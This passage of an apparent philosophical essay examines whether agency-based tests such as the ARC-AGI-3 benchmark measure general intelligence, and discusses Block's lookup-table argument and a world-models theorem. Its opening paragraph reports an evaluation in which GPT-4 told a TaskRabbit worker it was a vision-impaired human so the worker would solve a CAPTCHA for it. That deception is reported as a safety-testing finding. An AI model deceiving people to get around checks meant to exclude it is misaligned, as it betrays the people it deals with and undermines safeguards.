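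Calderonio describes an early attempt, in which the Alignment Research Center gave GPT-4 a web browser and a server on which it could run code. When GPT-4 faced a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, the testers suggested using TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people to do small jobs. The worker it contacted asked whether it was a robot. After another prompt to reason, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The lie was a competent response to an unexpected question, but people had prompted the model both when it faced the CAPTCHA and when it had to answer the worker.

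Models now need much less help. By late 2026 the leading ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, running programs, reading the error messages and trying again. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complained that models struggle with long tasks and depend heavily on people, but this is now much less true of software work. In 2007, Legg and Hutter discussed a test of how well a program could compress text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it, and noted that a good compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. That doubt is also much weaker now, because models that started out by predicting text have become capable agents, although this took a great deal of further training.

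Answering without acting is therefore more a way of using a language model than a kind of system. If the agency clause excludes a model in a chat window but includes the same model running in a loop, it classifies the setup around the model. A commenter on Leiter Reports raises a related problem by asking what "it" refers to when people ask whether a language model is intelligent. It could refer to the model, one conversation, or the whole service.

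A language model should be judged by what it can do when it has the means to act. A woman giving directions to a bakery over the phone is still generally intelligent, because she could go and find it herself. A language model deserves the same allowance if it does well in a loop where it issues commands and sees the results. This has to be tested, because a model might answer single questions brilliantly but lose track of its task after three commands. There would be some reason to exclude such a model, since it couldn't reliably use what it knows to pursue a goal.

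Even agents that can work for a day usually start when somebody tells them to. Calderonio asks whether a machine will ever act "without somebody pressing the start button", and imagines a car factory that runs by itself once someone has pressed the button. When a part is missing, the robots redesign the car to work without it instead of halting. Calderonio says the robots didn't decide to adapt, because they were only executing a program that already provided for adapting.

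If the car crashes, who pressed the button may matter a great deal for responsibility, Calderonio's main subject, but it matters much less for intelligence. A dog that fetches a toy on request is no less clever than one that fetches it unasked, and a factory that can work around a missing part is more flexible than one that stops.

The need for a button may also reflect companies' choices more than models' limits. One reply on Leiter Reports calls the lack of independent goals "probably more like a product choice", since companies want predictable products, and mentions research on agents that develop their own goals. Suppose someone set a timer to send a language model the same message every morning, telling it to decide what was worth doing that day and then do it. The timer wouldn't make the model any more intelligent, but the model's choices might be revealing. Noticing that the town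 needed a bakery and working out how to open one would show an ability that tests with assigned goals leave out, while spending the day renaming files would show a weakness that answering other people's questions might never have exposed.

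## ARC-AGI-3: a test of agents in environments they have never seen

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games with no stated rules, instructions or objective, so an agent has to work out what to aim for. Its designers meant every game to be new to whoever plays it. It is probably the most direct test anyone has built of the agency definition of general intelligence.

### Counting the practice as well as the wins

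The games draw on *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it has had. Suppose two programs both win nine rounds in ten of a new card game, one after twenty practice hands and the other after twenty million. Their success rates are equal, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. A program whose author had written in the winning strategy would hardly count as intelligent.

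His reason is that, with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a program excellent at one task while it remains useless at everything else. Deep Blue's builders relied mainly on built-in knowledge and fast search, and KataGo's on practice games.

The definition addresses a gap in Legg and Hutter's formula, which ranked the veteran of the Two Coins Game above the newcomer even though only the newcomer had adapted to anything. Chollet would account for how much of the veteran's performance came from experience, which requires a tester to know how much experience each player has had.

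Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consisted of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept the format and made the rules harder. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set and 300 seconds to solve one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The solver never has to intervene in anything, which is the weakness Legg and Hutter saw in the C-Test. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, therefore switched to games for the third version, launched in March 2026.

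### A game without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The available actions vary by game and can include pressing any of five keys, undoing a move and clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

An invented game can illustrate the four abilities the foundation wants to test. The player presses keys to see what happens, and a blue square moves (exploration). The player sees the square stop at grey cells and push red ones, and forms a theory of how the game works (modelling). The player notices a red outline in one corner and guesses that the red cells belong inside it (goal-setting). The player then has to find a sequence of pushes that gets the cells there, and change it if something unexpected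 happens (planning).

The third ability, goal-setting, is somewhat narrower than its name suggests. The foundation writes of the agent's "own intrinsic drive", but its standard prompt tells a language model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model can also see which level it has reached, which indicates when it has succeeded. The designers have chosen the final goal, and the player has to discover what counts as winning. This is more than most tests require, but much less than Weinbaum and Veitas wanted, which was agents that find their own problems.

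To limit the effect of prior knowledge, the designers base the games only on what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, that shapes can be symmetrical and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things or conventions such as green for "go". Since most of what players already know doesn't help them, nobody has to measure how much each player knows.

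### The score

The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. For each level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of actions the AI took. The level score is

S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

and an unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. The total is the average over all the games.

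Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the AI scores 5.92/15, or 39%, despite finishing four levels out of five. There is also a cap. A player can't score more than the weighted share of the levels it finished, here 10/15, however quickly it finished them. (The foundation's text puts the maximum for a single level at 115%, but the formula squares the 1.15 and gives 132%. The cap keeps the score for a whole game from going above 100% in either case.)

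Squaring heavily penalizes trial and error. An AI that takes 100 actions over a level with a baseline of 10 scores 1%. But a model can reason for an hour between moves without lowering its score, because the foundation chose to let the number of actions stand in for data, time, computing and risk, a decision it calls "opinionated". This suits a world that waits for the player, but the woman in the strange town could miss the last bus while she thinks.

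To set the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game without instructions at a test centre in San Francisco. For each level, it ranked the people who finished by their number of actions and used the upper-middle result as the baseline, such as the third best of five. People who gave up on a level therefore have no effect on its baseline. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed every level. This is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, so most people might still fail a particular game.

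A score of 100% is therefore well above what an ordinary person would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low figure, but the scoring method should produce a human average far below 100%.

### What makes two games different

The designers use a practical check to decide whether a new game is really new or an old one with different colours. They ask whether one program could solve both games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game takes a 300-line program to solve, and a single program of 300 lines or fewer can solve both, the games share most of their logic and are probably too similar.

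This is a decent way to tell a new environment from a new instance of an old one. Two chess opponents with different styles would count as the same environment because one program can play them both. The result can depend on the programming language, just as Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the reference machine, but a threshold as large as 50% should make small differences unimportant.

But the check compares the games only with each other, not with what the agent has seen before. The games could all differ from one another and still be familiar to a model that had trained on many similar ones. The designers also required each game to differ from existing video games, and they keep most of the games secret. Only 25 are public, while 55 are for testing commercial models and another 55, which the foundation guards more closely, are for its annual competition. The secret games are harder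 than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

Scores on the public games therefore mean very little. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying the moves of human players. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a more interesting system in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A language model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and then plans with it. But when a game went badly, the team ran it again with a stronger model and kept the better score, which is hard to reconcile with testing how an agent handles a game it has never seen.

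### From under 1% to 100%

Before the full launch, the foundation held a month-long contest in the summer of 2025 with three public preview games and three hidden ones. The second-place program, Blind Squirrel, built a graph in which each screen it reached was a point and each action was an arrow from one screen to the next. With such a graph, a program can track which actions it has not tried and avoid going in circles, without understanding the game. Blind Squirrel scored 6.71% on the hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58%.

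Both programs explored as many possibilities as they could in the hope that a winning sequence would turn up. In a strange town this would amount to walking down every street until one of them had a bakery in it. It can work where there are few streets and wrong turns are harmless, so some success at these games requires very little understanding. For the full benchmark, the designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed exceptions for tutorials. (In the first level of one game, random play wins once in 355.)

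Leading language models did worse at first, although they faced different games. The table gives results for the games the foundation uses to test commercial models. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup adds memory features that the model's developer designed.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
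| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the 79% for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in another post. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which has one score per model, lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2. That is so far above 79% that it presumably comes from an adapted setup.

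The same page shows that a model can do well on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles and badly on ARC-AGI-3's games. In October a DeepSeek model scored 78.1% on the puzzles but 5.8% on the games. GPT-5.6 Sol's family had reached 92.5% on the puzzles when Sol scored 7.8% on the games. These gaps appear to support Legg and Hutter's suspicion that an insightful spectator may be a poor agent, although much of Sol's gap turned out to have another cause.

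### Is a memory outside help?

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics could barely play these games. They found that the official software threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared as well.

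OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

The foundation had good reasons to distrust software built around a model for these games. It had hired researchers to develop such software using three of the public games, then tested it on the whole public set. With software from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such software doesn't carry over to unseen games. That seems a little strong, since neither game was among the three and the software helped on one of them. Still, it is fair to worry that a high score might reflect the ingenuity of the people who wrote the software.

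The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's response to OpenAI. He rules out software that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize now reports results from both setups.

GPT-6 Astra's results show how much the memory matters:

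| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning was hardly necessary when the model kept its memory, but it mostly helped when the model did not, perhaps because the model then had to reconstruct so much each turn.

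The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% as a reason to discount the higher figure. This seems wrong under the agency definition, because the adapted setup contains no information about the games and the system has to learn about them by playing. A woman who forgot her reasoning at every street corner and had only her notes would also struggle in a strange town, and we would blame her memory. If we judge a system as it arrives in a new environment, the memory it normally works with is part of what we are judging.

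The standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model decides what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games in the standard setup. Fable 5.2's lead there is a real advantage, even though GPT-6.2 Astra does slightly better with the adapted setup.

### How Astra plays

ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact shorthand for each game in its notes. In one game with mechanisms of adjustable length, it wrote down the position of each control, the current lengths and an ordered list of changes to make. When the testers also let it run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards, starting with one for finding its way and then adding others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

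At maximum effort with the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they eventually won. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally uses about as many actions as a person.

Astra was expensive to run, however. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra would score lower because of this on Goertzel's efficient version of Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill, and by that measure Astra did very well within each game.

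### Practice on similar games

The history of the earlier ARC tests gives some grounds for suspecting that Astra had a lot of relevant experience *before* the games. The organisers kept part of each puzzle set secret, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the most closely guarded part "theoretically free from leakage". But a developer doesn't need the secret puzzles to prepare a model for them. The model can invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, and the developer can repeat this millions of times. If the secret puzzles are of the same kind, hardly anything about them will then be new to the model.

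The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two ARC sets, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model still labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the code ARC puzzles use. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but much weaker evidence that training on it raised the model's scores, because people have been discussing ARC puzzles online since 2019.

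The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months. Anyone can model new games on the 25 public ones. The foundation tries to discount systems specially prepared for the benchmark, but only "to the extent possible". It can control the prompt and the software around a commercial model much more easily than it can find out what the model was trained on.

Some of the rise probably reflects a more general improvement, because models have also improved at other games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a challenge in the sequel, which came out after the model's training data ended, though a sequel is only partly new. Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz,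 says that Fable 5.2 is substantially better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for.

A result from July was less encouraging. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, had models play the complicated board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that the models learned from experience. These models were older than GPT-6. Improving from one long game to the next is also harder than learning the rules of a short one, but it is closer to what the woman would have to do if she stayed in the town.

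If developers did train their models on thousands of imitation games, the real ones would still be unfamiliar in the sense that nobody had prepared the models for any of them in particular. In the same way, nobody prepared the woman for this town, although she has been to plenty of others. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games, so practice on similar games doesn't disqualify a player. But after enough practice, a high score is evidence that the model can handle a new puzzle game on a grid, and weaker evidence of how it would cope with anything else.

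The score doesn't show how much to allow for a model's earlier practice on similar games. Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience, but the scoring formula includes only the number of actions taken during the test, so controlling for the rest depends on which games are chosen. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same gap. Two models that score 99% get the same credit, even if one had never seen anything like the games and the other had played a million imitations.

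Competitors in the foundation's annual contest openly prepare for the games. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that uses a freely available language model and runs on a single graphics card without internet access. It tries short batches of actions to test its guesses about the rules, then saves the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any useful scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Frieder attributes the entry's result to many separate design and training choices, so much of the credit belongs to the people who made them. Still, no one trained the entry on the test games, and it had to discover their rules as it played.

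### The same models at the office

At about the time GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

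*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports similar results from an earlier round, in which the two leading models of the time averaged 65% on tasks that included graphic design and planning research projects. Among the reasons it gives for why benchmark scores overstate how much useful work AI systems can do are that benchmarks tend to compare new systems with older ones rather than with people, that they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them.

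The models' difficulty with Epoch's tasks more likely comes from the lack of a clear sign of success than from an inability to transfer what they have learned. A model drafting an article has to judge whether the main finding is the right one and whether the draft is good enough, whereas a player in ARC-AGI-3 finds out at once that a plan has worked, by reaching the next level. Epoch's tasks are also not especially unfamiliar, since language models were trained on an enormous number of research articles and probably far fewer descriptions of new games.

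ARC-AGI-3 also compares models with members of the public who walked into a test centre, while Epoch compares them with staff it hired for their ability to do the job. Most of the people who set the baseline for the games would presumably fail Epoch's tasks too, and nobody would doubt their general intelligence because of it. Epoch's results are a good reason not to give Astra a researcher's job, but a weaker reason to deny that it has general intelligence under the agency definition, which doesn't require expert performance at anything.

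### What a pass would mean

ARC Prize said at the start that an AI would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency, on average, across all the secret games the first time it saw them. It now says that Astra has cleared the bar for working out how unfamiliar environments behave and achieving goals in them without specific instructions. It does not say that Astra is an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The real world is more complicated and open-ended than the games, which have a narrow format and a definite solution to each level, and in which the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

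Marcus (2026) largely agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He finds the result impressive and is pleased that the model builds explicit symbolic descriptions of the games, an approach he has long recommended. But he thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

High scores on the secret games satisfy the agency definition if general intelligence is a matter of degree. The models act, see what happens and adjust as they pursue a goal whose details they have to discover. They do this in dozens of games with different rules, which is broader evidence of transfer than any of the experiments with dogs provided, even allowing for some practice on similar games. If the definition requires competence in every kind of unfamiliar environment, even a score of 100% isn't nearly enough, because every game has the same kind of screen,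 only a handful of controls and a world that changes only when the player acts.

A low score is harder to interpret. The woman's dog would score zero because it can't use the controls, and GPT-5.6 Sol did badly partly because the software kept deleting its reasoning.

The foundation calls the gap it wants to measure between AI and humans "definitionally a moving target", so it expects to replace each test once machines can pass it. This is more candid than the shifting standards Hofstadter complained about, but it means that passing any one test will never be enough. For the next versions, ARC Prize is considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and innovate in an open-ended way, though few of the people who played the games in San Francisco would do well on such tests.

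## A giant lookup table and the question of "real" intelligence

The program that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human players' moves is a small lookup table, a list that pairs each situation with a stored response. It has no general intelligence, as any game missing from its list will show. If the list covered every possible game, the program would still only be looking up responses, but no test could reveal this.

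### Aunt Bertha's answers

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine of this kind taking an hour-long Turing test. People can type only so fast, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. A large and clever team records on tape every conversation in which the machine's half makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

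The machine is very simple. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues in the same way.

This machine would answer sensibly whatever the judge typed, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of it and wrote it down. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

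Block doesn't think a system has to work as humans do to be intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He also doesn't think a machine's intelligence always belongs to its programmers. If they gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents contributed to it.

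He compares the table to a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so his brilliant play is not evidence that he is brilliant himself.

### A table for an agent

Block argues that the same method would work for a robot that moves around. Its eyes could work like film cameras, sending a series of pictures made of black and white dots. At a given resolution there are finitely many possible pictures, and so finitely many series of pictures in a given time. In principle, programmers could store a movement for each series.

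To see how large the table would be, suppose an agent receives one of just 16 possible observations each turn. There are 16 possible histories after one turn, 256 after two and 16^*t* after *t* turns. (The table doesn't have to list the agent's past actions separately, because earlier entries fix them.) A table for 50 turns would need about 10^60 entries. One for 100 turns would need about 10^120, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 could receive far more than 16 different observations, because a single screen has 4,096 cells in up to 16 colours, which allows about 10^4,932 different screens.

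Block argues that a giant lookup table counts against defining intelligence as the capacity to behave in a certain way, even though nobody will ever build one. He reasons that such a definition is a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely imaginable case can refute a claim like that. If someone defined a forgery as a copy that experts can tell from the original, an imaginary perfect forgery would show that the definition was wrong, even if no forger could make one.

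Writing on Daily Nous in 2026, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the lookup table to challenge Chen and colleagues' argument that language models already have general intelligence. Maudlin accepts that we judge other people by their behaviour, but points out that we also know they are people, with brains like ours. He compares this to shopping for fruit. We can normally tell at a glance that fruit in a grocery was grown, but a glance wouldn't be enough if we knew that many people had been making imitation fruit.

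Another commenter asked whether a machine's outputs alone could ever persuade Maudlin that it was intelligent. Maudlin said no, and that the table's size was irrelevant. He argued that once we know an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how large such a system has to be. He thinks language models show that it can be much smaller than the universe.

The comparison with fruit is good, because the strength of behavioural evidence does depend on what else could have produced the behaviour. But the last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, and the table shows only that good outputs don't guarantee intelligence. The models' size is also evidence in their favour, since a system far too small to store all its answers must produce many of them in some other way.

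### Nothing is unfamiliar to the table

Suppose someone puts the table in a robot and sends the robot to the strange town to find breakfast. It follows the smell of bread, finds the bakery closed and asks a passer-by about cafés. It is an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next. It would also do well on the tests for goals that the CoinRun agent showed were needed. If someone secretly swapped its left and right controls, it would soon correct for the change, because the table also lists histories in which the controls are swapped.

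A giant lookup table can never show transfer, however well it performs, because its designers prepared it for every environment and so none is unfamiliar to it. The agency definition's transfer requirement therefore excludes the table, as Block and Maudlin would want, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula would give a large enough table a nearly perfect score.

But a tester could not reach this verdict just by watching the robot find its café. The tester would also have to find out how the robot became competent, and a definition that requires this is no longer based on behaviour alone. Block says that only a "partly etiological" idea of intelligent behaviour, one that considers its causes, can separate a machine's own intelligence from its programmers'.

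The same question arose about wasps, which might have evolved to deal with missing prey, and about language models, which might have practised on imitation games, so it isn't a special exception for the lookup table. The agency definition isn't purely behavioural, because it requires the environment to be unfamiliar.

A defender could say that asking about an agent's history is still different from looking inside it, since we can find out which fences a dog has met without knowing anything about its brain. This distinction is useful for dogs and programs, but Block has a case that tests it. He imagines that the table came into existence by cosmic accident. It has no designers and no experience, so every environment is unfamiliar to it, and it succeeds in all of them. Under the agency definition, it would be about as generally intelligent as anything could be.

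Block thinks the accidental table would be just as stupid as the other one, because both process information in the same elementary way. To exclude it, the definition would have to count the stored entries as preparation, and someone would have to look inside to find them. The accident is too unlikely to affect how anyone should test a real machine, but it is a serious problem for the claim that meeting the three conditions is sufficient for general intelligence.

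### The best case for behaviour alone

Legg and Hutter accept that Block's giant lookup table would count as intelligent, a conclusion he finds absurd. They admit that his machine is "worrisome" and that it challenges every test based on external behaviour. But an agent with a very high score can, by definition, operate successfully in a wide range of environments. They say they don't care whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an "unfeasibly gigantic" table.

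One can defend this by asking why the table seems stupid. The tables we know, such as phone books and the program that replays ARC-AGI-3 moves, are useless when we need something that isn't on the list. We think poorly of them largely because we expect them to fail in new situations, and that expectation is wrong for Block's table. His comparison with Jones doesn't settle the matter, because Jones would play badly if the grandmasters left, whereas the table would keep working without its programmers.

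This seems to be the best reply open to a pure behaviourist, and it is consistent. But anyone who accepts it has to say that the table is as intelligent as a person who would do and say all the same things, even though only the person works out what to do.

Another option is to add a condition that rules out the table. Responding to an early version of Block's paper, Dennett suggested that an intelligent system must respond sensibly without needing exponentially more resources as the number of steps grows. Legg and Hutter report that David Dowe wanted a system to have a compressed representation of its subject, which would exclude a list of every answer.

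Block replies that Dennett concedes his point by adding a condition on how a system processes information. He also thinks the condition is either too strict or too lax. Humans may fail it if it requires a system to avoid the combinatorial explosion completely, since our own methods may only postpone the explosion. But if postponing it for long enough is sufficient, a cleverly abridged table might pass.

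Testers could also try to continue the conversation past the table's limit. A table that covers 100 turns has no response for turn 101. Block replies that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years.

A better and more modest defence is to treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence rather than as what intelligence consists of. No system that could exist can store answers to more than a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet. If a system does well in many situations that its makers couldn't foresee, it must be doing something other than looking up answers.

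Block warns that a smaller table combined with conversational tricks could still fool people. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist, could for example turn "You don't agree with me" into a question about why the speaker thought so. Real people get bored, misread sentences and ramble, so a table with such tricks might seem as human as many of them for an hour. The warning is fair for conversations with gullible judges, but it is much less of a worry for a long task in an unfamiliar environment, where these tricks don't help with steps like opening a locked door.

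### Turing's replacement and Searle's room

Turing could have answered Block in another way, because he didn't claim to say what thinking is. In a later chapter, Block reads him as giving a behaviourist definition of intelligence, but Turing set out to replace the question of whether machines can think. A replacement question can't be wrong in the way a definition is when it misclassifies the lookup table, although it can be a poor substitute for the original.

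Turing thought his new question was a good one because typed conversation can cover almost any subject and separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so appearance and speed don't affect the result. He accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it failed the test. He called this objection very strong, but said we needn't worry about it if some machine passed.

In one version of his question, Turing asked whether there are "imaginable digital computers" that would do well, given as much storage and speed as they needed. Block's machine is one, with a great deal of storage, so the answer is trivially yes. Turing was presumably more interested in programs that someone might really write, and for those his question is still worth asking.

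The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is a more ambitious attack than Block's. Searle imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the rules to choose which symbols to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

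Block's argument applies only to systems that look up stored answers, while Searle's is meant to apply to every program, including one that learns and reasons. Block thinks that some systems made of people shuffling symbols would be intelligent if the systems' inner states affected one another as ours do.

A common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Legg and Hutter also consider the system as a whole, but they don't insist that it understands anything. They say that if understanding makes no measurable difference, it isn't clear how to define it. If it does make a difference in some environment, their formula already includes that effect, because it covers performance in every well-defined environment.

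They likewise treat consciousness as relevant to their aim only if it affects performance, and they add that this doesn't rule out its existence. Consciousness is best kept out of the dispute about general intelligence, because a dog with very modest general intelligence may feel a great deal, while a table that could do anything might feel nothing. The woman at the station may care far more about whether her dog is frightened than about how well it solves problems, but the agency definition was not meant to cover feelings.

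### Reading a model from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough variety of goals must contain a model of its environment. The model gives the approximate probability of each result of each action in each situation. This theorem suggests that behaviour and inner workings are more closely connected than Block's argument implies, since his argument treats them as completely separable.

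The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent doesn't need an internal model. The theorem contradicts this for certain agents and environments. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent can always see which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences, and always acts the same way given the same goal and history.

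Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, not that it plans or has beliefs. For every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2, for example, its chance must be at least 80% of the best possible.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices and sees which it takes. Suppose a push opens the bakery's sticky door with probability 0.7, and the observer wants to find that probability. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can step left, then push the door on ten separate occasions, and succeed if the door opens at most *r* times. Or it can step right, do the same, and succeed if the door opens more than *r* times. Its first step shows which result it expects.

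| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* openings | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A competent agent switches from right to left when *r* reaches 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. An agent with a δ of 0.2 would have to switch at the same point, because the wrong choice on either side of it would reduce the agent's performance too much. The observer can repeat this for every action in every state and so build a complete model of the environment without looking inside the agent.

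If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Longer goals make the model more accurate, even if the agent often fails. For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent that does only half as well as possible on goals of up to 201 steps gives an estimate within about 0.07 of the true value.

The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about what happens next. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring the outcome it wants, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices.

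They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Does the table contain a model too?

The theorem implies that a behavioural test indirectly tests what is inside, since competent behaviour guarantees an internal model. This does not answer Block, because the theorem applies to any rule that turns goals and histories into actions, including a lookup table. If a table lists a good action for every goal and history, an observer can look up the same choices about the door, see where the listed action switches and arrive at 0.7. The table therefore contains a model of the world in exactly the sense that the theorem proves.

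That sense is weak. If a shop orders more umbrellas in wet months, its order book contains information about the weather, but the book doesn't forecast anything. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, but doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows. They are less careful when they say the agent "must have learned" the model. The programmed table learned nothing, since its programmers did all the learning, and the accidental table contains the same model even though nobody learned anything.

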